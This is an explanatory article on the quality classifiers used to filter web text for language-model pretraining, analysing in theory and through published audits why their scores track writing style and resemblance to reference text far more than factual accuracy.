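# What quality classifiers for pretraining data select for: style, resemblance to reference text, and truth

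## How web text is filtered before a language model is trained

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Developers first train it on a huge, varied collection of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model that they later tune to follow instructions. Much of the text comes from the web, and builders of open datasets usually take it from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has been growing since 2007. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, put the archive at around 250 billion pages, with three to five billion added every month.

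Most of this text is unfit for training as it stands because the archive is full of menus, adverts, keyword lists, gibberish and duplicates. Developers therefore pass the pages through a series of filters. One of the last is usually a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document. Developers discard documents that score below a chosen threshold. Whether the score is related to a page's truth depends on what the classifier was trained to imitate.

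Albalak and colleagues split any such filter into a utility function and a selection mechanism. The utility function v assigns a number to each document x, and the selection mechanism uses that number to decide whether to keep x. For example, it might keep x if v(x) > 0.9, or keep x with probability v(x). The split is useful because developers have changed the two parts separately.

### One page through the pipeline

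Suppose a home cook in the mountains writes a page explaining that pasta takes longer to cook there because water boils at a lower temperature when the air pressure is lower. FineWeb is one of the best-documented examples of how a page like this can end up in a training set. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the company Hugging Face built the dataset from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

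The crawler stores the page as raw HTML, with a cookie notice, a navigation menu and adverts around the cook's paragraphs. A text extractor has to separate those paragraphs from the rest. Common Crawl also offers an extracted text version, but the FineWeb team found too much menu text left in it, so they ran their own extractor on the raw pages.

The next step applies hand-written rules. A blocklist of web addresses removes adult sites, a language detector keeps pages it scores at 0.65 or higher for English, and further rules from earlier datasets check word counts, repetition and similar surface statistics. About 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) remained after this step.

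Next the pipeline removes near-copies. A program cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words, applies 112 hash functions to them and keeps the smallest value from each function. It sorts the 112 values into 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as copies if all eight values agree in any one group. For two pages with similarity s, the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 77 percent at s = 0.75 and 98.8 percent at s = 0.85. One page from each cluster survives, picked at random. There is a trap in this step. When the team first removed copies across all 96 snapshots at once, the oldest snapshots lost as much as 90 percent of their text, and in the 2013 snapshot that they examined the remainder was worse than what had gone, with more adverts and more lists of keywords. They went back to removing copies within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens.

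A last set of rules cut this to 15 trillion. Some came from C4, an older Google dataset. Three new ones drop a page if at most 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 percent of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The team found these three by computing more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse dataset and setting thresholds where the two distributions diverged. They then trained small models on the filtered text and kept the rules that raised scores on standard tests. The rules don't check whether water really boils at a lower temperature at altitude. The cook's page passes if it is written in full paragraphs, but might be dropped if it gives the same advice as a list of short lines.

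What survives the rules is the web pool, the large and still mostly uncurated collection from which a quality classifier selects.

### Resemblance to a reference set

Early quality classifiers are no longer used, but later ones follow the same logic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the one used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The team wanted web pages that resembled a reference set, a smaller collection they assumed to be good. It contained Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. Unfiltered Common Crawl pages served as the negative examples. The team reduced each document to a table of hashed word counts and fitted a logistic regression to estimate how likely the document was to belong with the reference set, so "quality" partly meant resembling pages that Reddit users had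 upvoted.

The selection rule was random. In code, the team kept a document if `np.random.pareto(9) > 1 − score`. That function draws a number X with P(X > x) = (1 + x)⁻⁹, so a document with score s stays with probability

P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

The filter always keeps a document that scores 1. A document that scores 0.9 has a 42 percent chance of being kept, one that scores 0.5 has a 2.6 percent chance, and one that scores 0 has a 1 in 512 chance. Brown and colleagues chose this rule to take mostly high-scoring documents while including some text unlike the reference set. Their web data shrank from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) gives the discarded share as about 98.7 percent.

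A second early design dispenses with the contrast class. *CCNet* (2019) scores a page by its perplexity under a small language model of Wikipedia, which predicts each word from the four before it. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₄ … wᵢ₋₁) )

so a low value means that the page's word sequences are the kind one meets in Wikipedia. Accounts of the cut-off differ. Penedo and colleagues describe a dataset made with this pipeline as keeping the text of low perplexity, whereas *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* describes the method as keeping a middle band. The difference has consequences, because a middle band also throws out text that is too predictable, such as boilerplate.

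*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) moved away from encyclopedias and books as reference text. Its classifier, usually called the DCLM classifier, is a fastText model, which averages learned vectors for a document's words and passes the average through a linear layer. This is fast enough to run on billions of pages. According to *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), the classifier's positive examples are OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and high-scoring posts from ELI5, the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". These are explanations addressed to someone who asked, and many ELI5 posts are chatty. The home cook might therefore score fairly well with this classifier, and better than with a Wikipedia filter.

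### Scores copied from a language model

The other influential design of 2024 has no reference set at all. Penedo and colleagues asked a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to rate 460,000 FineWeb pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and trained a small classifier to reproduce the ratings. The large model is the teacher model, and the rating is the educational score. The prompt builds the score up one point at a time:

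| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among adverts or other irrelevant matter |
| 2 | Elements that bear on education, though perhaps superficial, disorganised or incoherently written |
| 3 | Suitable for educational use, introduces key concepts from school curricula, coherent |
| 4 | Highly useful up to grade-school level, clear and consistent in style, like a textbook chapter |
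| 5 | Outstanding for teaching at that level: detailed reasoning, easy to follow, no extraneous content |

The team aimed the prompt at school level so that the teacher model would not favour technical pages such as paper abstracts. Every criterion from the second point upwards mentions how the text is written or organised, but no criterion mentions whether it is correct. The teacher model may still give a page a lower score for errors it detects, since a page of mistakes teaches badly, but the instructions don't require it to check for them.

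Running a 70-billion-parameter model over all of FineWeb would have cost far too much, so the team used a smaller model to predict its ratings. An embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression fitted to 410,000 of the ratings predicts the page's score from those numbers. On the other 50,000 pages, this classifier reached an F1 score of 82 percent at separating pages rated 3 or more from the rest. F1 combines the share of selected pages that were rated 3 or more with the share of all pages rated 3 or more that the classifier selected. Because Llama also rated the test pages, the F1 score measures how closely the classifier matches Llama's ratings, not whether those ratings were right. The team tried several thresholds and chose 3 because it gave the best balance of test results. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours. The filter kept 1.3 trillion of the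 15 trillion tokens, and the team named the result FineWeb-Edu.

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Both 2024 classifiers soon became standard tools. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tried both when selecting a high-quality web subset for its OLMo 2 models, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). But each filter discards about nine tenths of its pool, and developers were by then training on 15 trillion tokens or more. Newer pipelines therefore combine several scores and use them to sort text as well as delete it.

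GneissWeb, from IBM, keeps about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Emami Gohari and colleagues paired the DCLM classifier with a second fastText model of their own. A language model wrote 190,000 of the second model's 200,000 positive reference examples, in the form of textbooks, stories and blog posts. The team also added a readability formula, which is almost purely a measure of style. It adds the number of words to the number of very short words and divides the total by the number of sentences. Because scientific and medical pages naturally read as harder, the team set its cut-offs by subject.

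*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues at Nvidia, 2024) combined the DCLM classifier with two educational classifiers, each imitating a different teacher model. Each classifier ranks all documents and sorts them into twenty equal buckets, numbered 0 to 19. A document takes the highest of its three numbers, so one classifier can put it in the top bucket. That bucket held 12.6 percent of all tokens. It would have held about 5 percent of documents if the classifiers had agreed perfectly, and about 15 percent if their top picks had not overlapped at all. The classifiers therefore seem to rank very different documents highest, though the comparison is rough because it sets tokens against documents. The team then trained a partly finished model on each bucket and used its scores on nine tests to group the buckets into five quality labels, so "high quality" in this dataset means text that helped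 on those tests.

Su and colleagues also stopped applying hand-written rules to high-scoring text, because they found that the rules removed 18 percent of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly. They kept low-scoring pages but had a 12-billion-parameter model rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia, to remove noise and keep the information. If the rewriting worked as intended, it would also keep a page's false claims and state them in better prose. The finished dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them machine-written.

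*Olmo 3* (2025) describes Ai2's next pipeline, which produced the dataset Dolma 3. The pipeline starts with 252.6 billion documents. Rules cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates leaves 9.7 billion. A fastText classifier then scores the remainder. Its positive examples are the DCLM pair plus two collections of conversations with chatbots, and its negative examples are ordinary web text. The team sorted the documents into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, making 480 bins, then chose how much to draw from each and which good text to repeat. The final mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of the original documents. That is close to GPT-3's ratio, but most of the loss now comes from rules and removing duplicates.

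The newest detailed account is the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the company Reflection published in November 2026. Removing near-copies cut Reflection's English web data from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion. Rules then cut it to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier, which kept the top nine of twenty tiers, cut it to 6.7 trillion. Before building that classifier, Reflection's researchers tested the two from 2024, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, on a small set of pages they had labelled good or bad by hand. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good page scores above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance. The DCLM classifier reached 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu 0.52. Reflection's own classifier, trained on several hundred thousand pages labelled by a language model, reached 0.91.

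These results show that laboratories differ in what they mean by "quality". They are not a fair ranking of the classifiers, because the researchers picked the pages to expose particular failures, such as misjudging good writing on taboo subjects, and a classifier trained to Reflection's idea of quality had the advantage on Reflection's test. Reflection's deciding test was a different one, which measured how much computing a model needed to predict held-out text equally well.

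Filters for other languages have followed the same pattern. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) train classifiers to distinguish instruction data, exam questions and Wikipedia-based text from random web pages. They assume the web pages are mainly "boilerplate, informal prose, or noise", so informal writing counts as low quality by assumption. The classifiers transfer well between languages. One trained only on Nordic languages ranked French pages much as one trained on French did (rank correlation 0.88). The researchers hypothesise that quality reflects, among other things, logical and factual coherence, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their classifiers detect meaning or only formatting habits that the positive examples share across languages.

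The methods described above come from developers who publish them. Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies often treat their curation methods as trade secrets. In February 2025, Emami Gohari and colleagues found that the data behind leading models was still inaccessible, including the data for Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose parameters anyone can download. The closed pipelines are probably similar to the open ones, since Penedo and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 both used educational classifiers like FineWeb-Edu's. But outsiders cannot examine the filtered text, so findings about open filters apply to closed ones only by analogy.

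### Style, truth and four cases

Style is how a text is written, which covers its register, fluency, layout and genre. Factuality is whether its claims are true. Both are properties of a document, while source reliability is how often the outlet or website that published it gets things right. A reliable newspaper sometimes prints a false story, and an unreliable website can list the correct train times.

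When a classifier responds to some feature of style in place of a property that people actually want, such as accuracy, that feature is a stylistic proxy. A proxy can work tolerably well for as long as the two go together. Crossing style with factuality gives four cases, here with the cook's subject:

| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | At high altitude the air pressure is lower, and water therefore boils at a lower temperature. | ok so up here water boils cooler bc theres less air pushing down, thats why ur pasta takes forever |
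| **False** | At high altitude the air pressure is lower, and water therefore boils at a higher temperature. | ok so up here water boils way hotter bc theres less air pushing down, thats why ur pasta is done so fast |

These labels are simplifications. A real page makes many claims, some right and some wrong, and "formal" here means whatever style a given filter favours, which for the DCLM classifier includes friendly explanations on Reddit. Text that is false and formal is also the obvious choice for data poisoning, which means placing text where developers will collect it in order to change a model's output.

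A filter that selected only for style would keep both formal sentences, in the left column, and drop both informal ones, in the right. A filter for accuracy would keep the true sentences, in the top row. Both filters would keep the true, formal sentence and drop the false, informal one, so comparing encyclopedia articles with ranting forum posts cannot tell the filters apart. They differ only on the false, formal sentence and the true, informal one.

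## What a quality score can and cannot say about truth, in theory

A filter that keeps the false, formal sentence and drops the true, informal one may just be a poor filter that more data or a larger model would fix. To see how much of the problem would remain, we can imagine a perfect classifier, one that has unlimited training data and makes the best possible use of every word, and work out what its score depends on.

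### The score of an ideal classifier

Training a classifier of the DCLM kind takes two piles of documents, one from the reference set and one from the web pool. Suppose the piles are equally large. Write p_ref(x) for the probability that a random draw from the reference set yields document x, and p_web(x) for the same probability in the web pool. If somebody shuffles the piles together and draws x, Bayes' rule gives the probability q that it came from the reference set:

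q = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

The usual training penalty for a score s is −log s when the document came from the reference set and −log(1 − s) when it came from the web. The average penalty for x is therefore −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s). Its slope, −q/s + (1 − q)/(1 − s), is zero only at s = q, so the ideal score is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

If we divide the top and bottom of this fraction by p_web(x) and write R(x) for the ratio p_ref(x) / p_web(x), we get s = R / (R + 1). A ratio of 1 gives a score of 0.5, and a ratio of 9 gives 0.9. The score always rises with the ratio, so an ideal classifier ranks documents by R. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) shows that other common penalties lead to the same ranking. Piles of unequal size also lead to the same ranking, because they only multiply the odds s/(1 − s) by a constant,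 according to the formula in *BORE* (2021), a paper on optimisation that relies on the same ratio.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) apply this result to quality filters in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They point out that a high score requires a document to be both likely in the reference set and unlikely on the web. Ranking by p_ref(x) alone, which is roughly what a perplexity filter like CCNet does, can produce a different order. The ratio predates web-scale filtering. Albalak and colleagues trace it to Moore-Lewis selection, a 2010 method for finding a particular kind of text, such as medical text, in a general collection. In that example, the method trains one language model on medical text and another on general text, then subtracts the second model's log-probability for a document from the first's.

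### Two documents that differ in one fact

Now take two documents that match word for word, except that one names Canberra as Australia's capital and the other names Sydney. Call them x_true and x_false. The ideal score puts the true one higher exactly when R(x_true) > R(x_false), which rearranges to

p_ref(x_true) / p_ref(x_false) > p_web(x_true) / p_web(x_false)

The left side is how many times as common the true version is as the false one in the reference set, and the right side is the same ratio for the web pool. An accurate reference set is not enough to give the true document a higher score, because the ratio must be higher there than in the web pool. Suppose the true version is 50 times as common as the false one in the reference set and 10 times as common on the web. Then R is five times as high for the true document, and if the false one scores 0.5, the true one scores 0.83. If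 the true version is 50 times as common in both collections, the two documents get the same score, even though both collections are nearly always right.

The inequality can also favor a false claim. Books printed before 2006 list nine planets, but Common Crawl dates almost entirely from after astronomers demoted Pluto that year. An ideal classifier with old textbooks as its reference set would probably give a page a lower score for listing eight planets.

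A quality score can in principle reflect whether a text's claims are true. The effect would be strongest for popular misconceptions, which edited text repeats less often than the web does.

The educational score comes from a regression on ratings, so its ideal value is different. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average rating that the teacher model would give the page. Two versions of a page would then get different ideal scores only if the teacher rated them differently. A 70-billion-parameter model could presumably spot the mistake about Sydney, but as the previous section noted, its instructions don't ask it to check for errors. Even if the mistake lowered the score, the page might still be kept. Penedo and colleagues rounded the predicted score to a whole number before comparing it with the threshold of 3, so a page whose score an error lowered from 4.0 to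 3.1 would stay in the dataset.

### What word counts and small embeddings can use

Real classifiers fall well short of these ideals, and the clearest example is fastText, the model behind the DCLM filter. It averages the vectors of a document's words and multiplies the average by a matrix. In *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, Zolotov and Kung (2017) proved that multiplying each word's vector by the matrix before averaging gives the same result. With only two classes, the classifier therefore reduces to a list of words with one fixed weight each, and word order has no effect. "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney" and "The capital is Sydney, not Canberra" contain the same words, so they get the same score regardless of how much data the classifier was trained on.

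An invented classifier, for example, starts at −1. It adds 0.6 for "according to", 0.8 for "is located in" and 0.1 for the name of either city, and subtracts 0.5 for "I" and 1.2 for "lol". Every other word has a weight of zero. The score is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the total.

| Sentence | Total z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| lol I only just found out Canberra is the capital of Australia | −1 − 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −2.6 | 0.07 |
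| According to the atlas, Australia's capital, Canberra, is located in the south-east. | −1 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| According to the atlas, Australia's capital, Sydney, is located in the south-east. | −1 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.62 |

A threshold of 0.5 keeps both formal sentences, one of which is false, and drops the casual true one. GPT-3's random selection rule would favor the formal sentences only a little less. It would keep each of them with a probability of 5.6 percent, about 21 times the casual sentence's 0.27 percent.

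Giving Canberra a larger weight than Sydney would not solve the problem. The true formal sentence would then score higher than the false one, but "Canberra is Australia's largest city", which is false, would gain just as much, because a word's weight counts whether or not the sentence is true. Also, this model adds its weights, while a real fastText model averages them, so on a 500-word page, swapping one city for the other changes the average by only 1/500 of the difference between their weights.

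Zolotov and Kung's proof leaves out refinements such as weights for pairs of neighbouring words, which Albalak and colleagues report in some quality filters. These weights could let a classifier favour some true statements over false ones. For example, it could learn a positive weight for "capital Canberra" and a negative one for "capital Sydney". But it would need enough training examples of those exact pairs, and the weights would not help with a page that phrased the same fact differently.

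The FineWeb-Edu classifier works from an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on word order. Penedo and colleagues froze the embedding model and trained only the regression on top of it, so the score can reflect a factual difference only as far as the embedding already does. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) offers evidence that small embedding models register such differences faintly. For each of 8,327 test passages, a language model wrote one near-copy with a single fact changed, such as beryllium for magnesium, and one faithful rewrite in a different style. Adeola then used an 80-million-parameter embedding model to measure how similar each was to the original, on a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. The near-copies averaged 0.992 and the faithful rewrites 0.827. The false near-copy was closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58 percent of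 cases.

If all embeddings have the same length, those figures mean that changing a fact moved the embedding about a fifth as far as changing the style. The comparison exaggerates the effect of style, because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. But even where the rewrites added the least length, the false copies stayed closer to the originals on average. Adeola also tested a different embedding model from FineWeb-Edu's, and *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that models vary. Negations and antonyms often misled the embedding models it tested, but sentence-t5-large handled every kind of edit well.

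A regression might still be able to use a faint difference, since it can magnify a small shift if the shift always has the same direction. But the direction has no fixed connection with falsehood, because the same edit, such as replacing magnesium with beryllium, can make one abstract false and correct another. When Adeola trained the embedding model to place faithful rewrites closer than altered copies, it still got the order right in only 29.4 percent of cases, up from 0.4 percent.

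Input length also limits what a quality score can cover. The FineWeb-Edu classifier accepts at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words of English. NVIDIA's documentation for a widely available version, *nemo_curator.stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu*, says that longer texts are cut off at the limit by default, so a false claim further down the page doesn't affect its score. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) instead scores longer texts in chunks and averages the results, so every passage counts but each has less effect on the score.

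### Selecting on a weak correlation

Filtered text could still be more accurate on average. A classifier that gives a page the same score whether it names Canberra or Sydney as Australia's capital may still remove adverts for miracle cures, which are full of false claims and use a distinctive vocabulary. The effect on average accuracy depends on the correlation between score and accuracy across the whole web pool.

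A simple model shows how much a given correlation is worth. Suppose that scores and accuracy both follow normal distributions, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and that the correlation between them is ρ. A document whose score is one standard deviation above average is then, on average, ρ standard deviations above average in accuracy. If a filter keeps the top tenth of documents, its cut-off lies at 1.28 standard deviations, and the kept documents have a mean score of

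φ(1.28) / 0.10 = 1.755

where φ is the height of the normal curve. Their mean accuracy is therefore 1.755 × ρ standard deviations above the pool's. The same arithmetic applies to any other trait, including style.

| Share kept | Mean score of kept text | Gain in a trait with ρ = 0.1 | Gain in a trait with ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.18 | 1.23 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.27 | 1.87 |

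The two 2024 filters each keep about a tenth of their pool. If such a filter's score correlated at 0.7 with formal style and 0.1 with accuracy (both figures are illustrative), the filter would shift style seven times as far as accuracy. About 95 percent of the kept documents would be more formal than the pool's median, but only 57 percent would be more accurate than the median.

A stricter threshold raises both averages but makes the score less informative about the text that remains. In this model, a correlation of 0.7 across the pool shrinks to 0.37 within the top tenth, and a correlation of 0.1 shrinks to 0.04. The kept documents all have high scores, so their scores vary little, and much of the remaining variation is unrelated to the trait.

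This is a mild case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines how the correlation between a measure and the goal changes when only the options scoring highest on the measure are kept, much as a web filter keeps only the top share of pages.

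The effect of stricter selection depends on the measure's errors, the part of it unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that when the errors are normally distributed and vary less than the goal, the correlation between measure and goal falls to zero as selection tightens, but the goal keeps rising. They call this case benign. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) similarly finds that when a measure equals the goal plus independent normal noise, selection improves the goal less than the measure but never lowers the goal. A filter with such errors would discard a lot of accurate text without lowering the average accuracy of what it kept.

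Tightening the selection can do harm when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the most extreme errors belong to the worst options, so tightening the selection drives the goal down to its minimum. The invented classifier above has a weakness of this kind. A junk page that repeats "according to" twenty times gets a total of 11 and a score of almost exactly 1, so a very strict threshold would select that page over any genuine paragraph. *Embedded Agency* also mentions an adversarial form of Goodhart's law, which here would mean somebody producing such pages on purpose.

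### Whether careful writing goes with accuracy

The correlation of 0.1 between score and accuracy used above may be too low. When Albalak and colleagues call text "high-quality", they mean that people wrote it and that it has probably been edited, and editors correct facts as well as punctuation. If careful style and accuracy go together in ordinary text, a filter for style also selects for some accuracy. If accuracy affects the score only through style, the correlation between score and accuracy is the score-style correlation multiplied by the style-accuracy correlation. With a score-style correlation of 0.7, a style-accuracy correlation of 0.14 gives the 0.1 used above, while one of 0.5 gives 0.35. At 0.35, keeping the top-scoring tenth of the text would raise average accuracy by 0.61 standard deviations, a substantial gain.

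Studies of health information give the objection some support. *Can Consumers Trust Web-Based Information About Celiac Disease?* examined 98 websites and found that more comprehensive sites were more accurate, while sites with personal testimonials were less accurate. *Data Exploration and Classification of News Article Reliability* compared reliable and unreliable news articles from the Covid-19 pandemic and found that 194 categories of vocabulary differed in frequency. "Business" and "office" were more common in the reliable articles, and "magic" and "legend" were more common in the unreliable ones. But these are mostly differences in subject, and a statistically significant difference can be too small to sort articles by.

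The relation also changes from one collection to the next. *Identifying Misinformation About Unproven Cancer Treatments on Social Media* used linguistic features to predict misinformation in two experiments, with 60 and 77 percent accuracy. With only a shortlist of the most consistent features, accuracy fell to 50 percent, no better than chance, and 73 percent. *Linguistic indicators for predicting the veracity of online health rumors* cites two studies in which false rumours contained fewer first-person pronouns than true reports, and one that found the opposite. The invented classifier penalises these pronouns, so its negative weight on "I" would improve accuracy in some collections and reduce it in others.

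*Quality of online health information about oral contraceptives from Hebrew-language websites* (Neumark, Flum and colleagues, 2012) scored 29 sites for accuracy and completeness, and separately for marks of credibility such as named authors, dates and cited sources, and found only a weak correlation between the two scores. The sites of Israel's health maintenance organisations had the highest average score for credibility, 80 percent, but averaged only 50 percent for accuracy and completeness. Sites devoted to contraception had the lowest average for credibility, 65 percent, and the highest for accuracy and completeness, about 67 percent. The first group had only four sites, so its averages are very uncertain, and marks of credibility are not the same as prose style. But the study illustrates that the kind of source with the most marks of credibility need not be the most accurate.

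When careful writing accompanies careful work, it is partly because both take effort, and language models have made the writing easier. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an online labour market that introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer called back then fell by 52 percent. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex writing was associated with better peer-review outcomes in manuscripts written without a language model's help, but with worse outcomes in manuscripts written with it. Neither study measured factual accuracy, but in both, the link between polished writing and good outcomes weakened or reversed when AI made the writing easier.

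The closest test for truth itself is an early one, *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019). Earlier studies had found that people leave traces in their style when they lie, and Schuster and colleagues tested whether machine-written falsehoods carry similar traces. They had a language model answer questions about news articles, labelled the answers true or false by hand, and trained a detector to separate them. The detector was right 71 percent of the time. They then inserted and deleted negations in New York Times articles, which reverses some statements and leaves the style almost intact. With two such changes per article, even a detector trained on examples of this kind of falsification was right only 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

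## Audits of the texts that filters keep and drop

Researchers can measure how closely quality scores track accuracy on the real web by auditing a filter. They run it over documents for which they already know, for example, the subject, the writer's location or the publisher's record for accuracy, and compare the scores. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) was the first audit to run reliable and unreliable news through a quality filter.

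### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's published description. Their reference set had 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and OpenWebText, an open copy of OpenAI's WebText. The negative examples were 240 million words of ordinary Common Crawl text. The best version of the classifier used single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and it correctly sorted 91.7 percent of new documents into reference text and web text.

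The team then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit an audit because they share a genre and the team could use each school's address to match its newspaper with census data. All the schools used the same website template and kept their archives online, so they are not a random sample. Most school articles scored lower than professional news, as one would expect from a filter whose reference set is full of professional journalism.

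A question-and-answer profile of a graduating student scored 0.001, while a report on the American football player Colin Kaepernick becoming the face of a Nike campaign scored 0.99. There is no reason to think the profile is less accurate than the report.

The team fitted a regression to 10,000 opinion pieces to estimate how much the score changed with each feature when the others stayed the same.

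| Feature of the opinion piece | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Entirely about Trump and the election, compared with food | +0.35 |
| Entirely about sports, compared with food | +0.25 |
| Entirely about music, compared with food | +0.11 |
| Entirely about Christmas, dress and holidays, compared with food | −0.06 |
| Twice as long | +0.09 |
| Contains a first- or second-person pronoun | −0.05 |

Subject made the most difference to the scores. An article four times as long as another scored about 0.18 higher, a difference more than three times the penalty for using "I" or "you". Together the features accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Length may be some indication of accuracy, since the more comprehensive sites in the study of coeliac disease websites were more accurate. But there is no obvious reason why a student's opinions on the election would be more accurate than a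 student's opinions on pizza.

Scores also varied with location. For 968 schools, the team compared each newspaper's average score with figures for the school and its area. With the other figures held fixed, the score rose by about 0.01 for every 14 percentage points of urban population in the county, every 17 percentage points of adults with a degree, every doubling of home values, and every quadrupling of the school's size. By these estimates, a newspaper would score about 0.13 higher if it came from a fully urban county, in a neighbourhood where 70 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, than if it came from a school of the same size in a fully rural county, where 20 percent have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000.

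All these measures together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Richer schools may have more time to check their articles, in which case the filter would select for some accuracy by favoring richer schools. Gururangan and colleagues did not check the articles' facts, so their data cannot rule this out.

### Essay grades and literary prizes

To compare its scores with human judgements of quality, the team ran the filter on 12,100 essays that trained readers had already graded for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The correlation between the grades and the filter's scores was 0.12, so grades accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in scores.

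The essay's subject affected its quality score far more than its grade did. Each candidate had responded to one of eight statements. Essays on whether advertisements make products look better than they are had an average quality score of 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a guided group averaged 0.05. The regression predicts about 0.70 for a poorly graded essay on advertisements and about 0.08 for a highly graded one on group travel. Gururangan and colleagues note that candidates tend to write about personal experiences in response to the travel statement, which would fit with the penalty for first-person pronouns in the school newspapers.

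Fiction and non-fiction books that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored well, but prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than the self-published novels in the BookCorpus dataset.

In these comparisons, the style the filter selected for was the vocabulary of particular subjects and genres. TOEFL essay graders largely judge how well a candidate writes English, and the filter's scores barely reflected that. Any link between good writing and accuracy can therefore do little to make the scores track accuracy, at least among essays of this kind.

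### Reliable and unreliable news

For the comparison that bears most directly on truth, the team used a list that Baly and colleagues had compiled in 2018 from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for factual reliability. They scored 9,900 articles from outlets with high ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones, and compared the two sets of scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any score t, let F(t) be the share of reliable outlets' articles that score t or less, and G(t) the same share for unreliable outlets. The test uses the largest gap between the two,

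D = max |F(t) − G(t)|

taken over all values of t. It gives the probability, p, that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if both groups had the same distribution of scores. The result was p = 0.085, above the customary cut-off of 0.05, so Gururangan and colleagues reported no difference.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that two groups are equal, but this study was large enough that it was unlikely to miss a large difference. A filter with threshold t keeps a share 1 − F(t) of the reliable outlets' articles and 1 − G(t) of the unreliable outlets' articles, so D is the largest difference in keep rates that any threshold could produce. With samples of this size, p = 0.085 corresponds to a D of about 0.019, so at any threshold the filter would have kept the two groups of articles at rates within about two percentage points of each other. The same limit applies to GPT-3's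 random selection rule, because a document's chance of being kept only rises with its score.

Because of sampling error, the gap among all such articles could be three or four points. It could be larger if articles from the same outlet tend to score alike, because the test treats every article as independent. But a filter that reliably separated trustworthy outlets from untrustworthy ones would have shown a much bigger gap.

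Separating true articles from false ones is a different matter, because the ratings describe outlets. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the articles from reliable outlets are false and 30 percent of those from unreliable outlets. If the filter responds to truth and to nothing else that differs between the outlets, then

gap between outlets = (0.30 − 0.05) × gap between true and false articles

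A two-point gap between outlets would therefore correspond to an eight-point gap between true and false articles. A filter that kept 58 percent of true articles and 50 percent of false ones would have produced roughly the result Gururangan and colleagues found. If the real gap between outlets were four points, the gap between true and false articles could be 16 points.

Differences in topic could also have hidden a modest penalty for inaccuracy. The filter gives political writing high scores, at least in school newspapers. If unreliable outlets publish more politics than reliable ones, this would raise their scores and could offset the penalty. The team had adjusted for topic when studying the opinion pieces, but here they compared the raw distributions.

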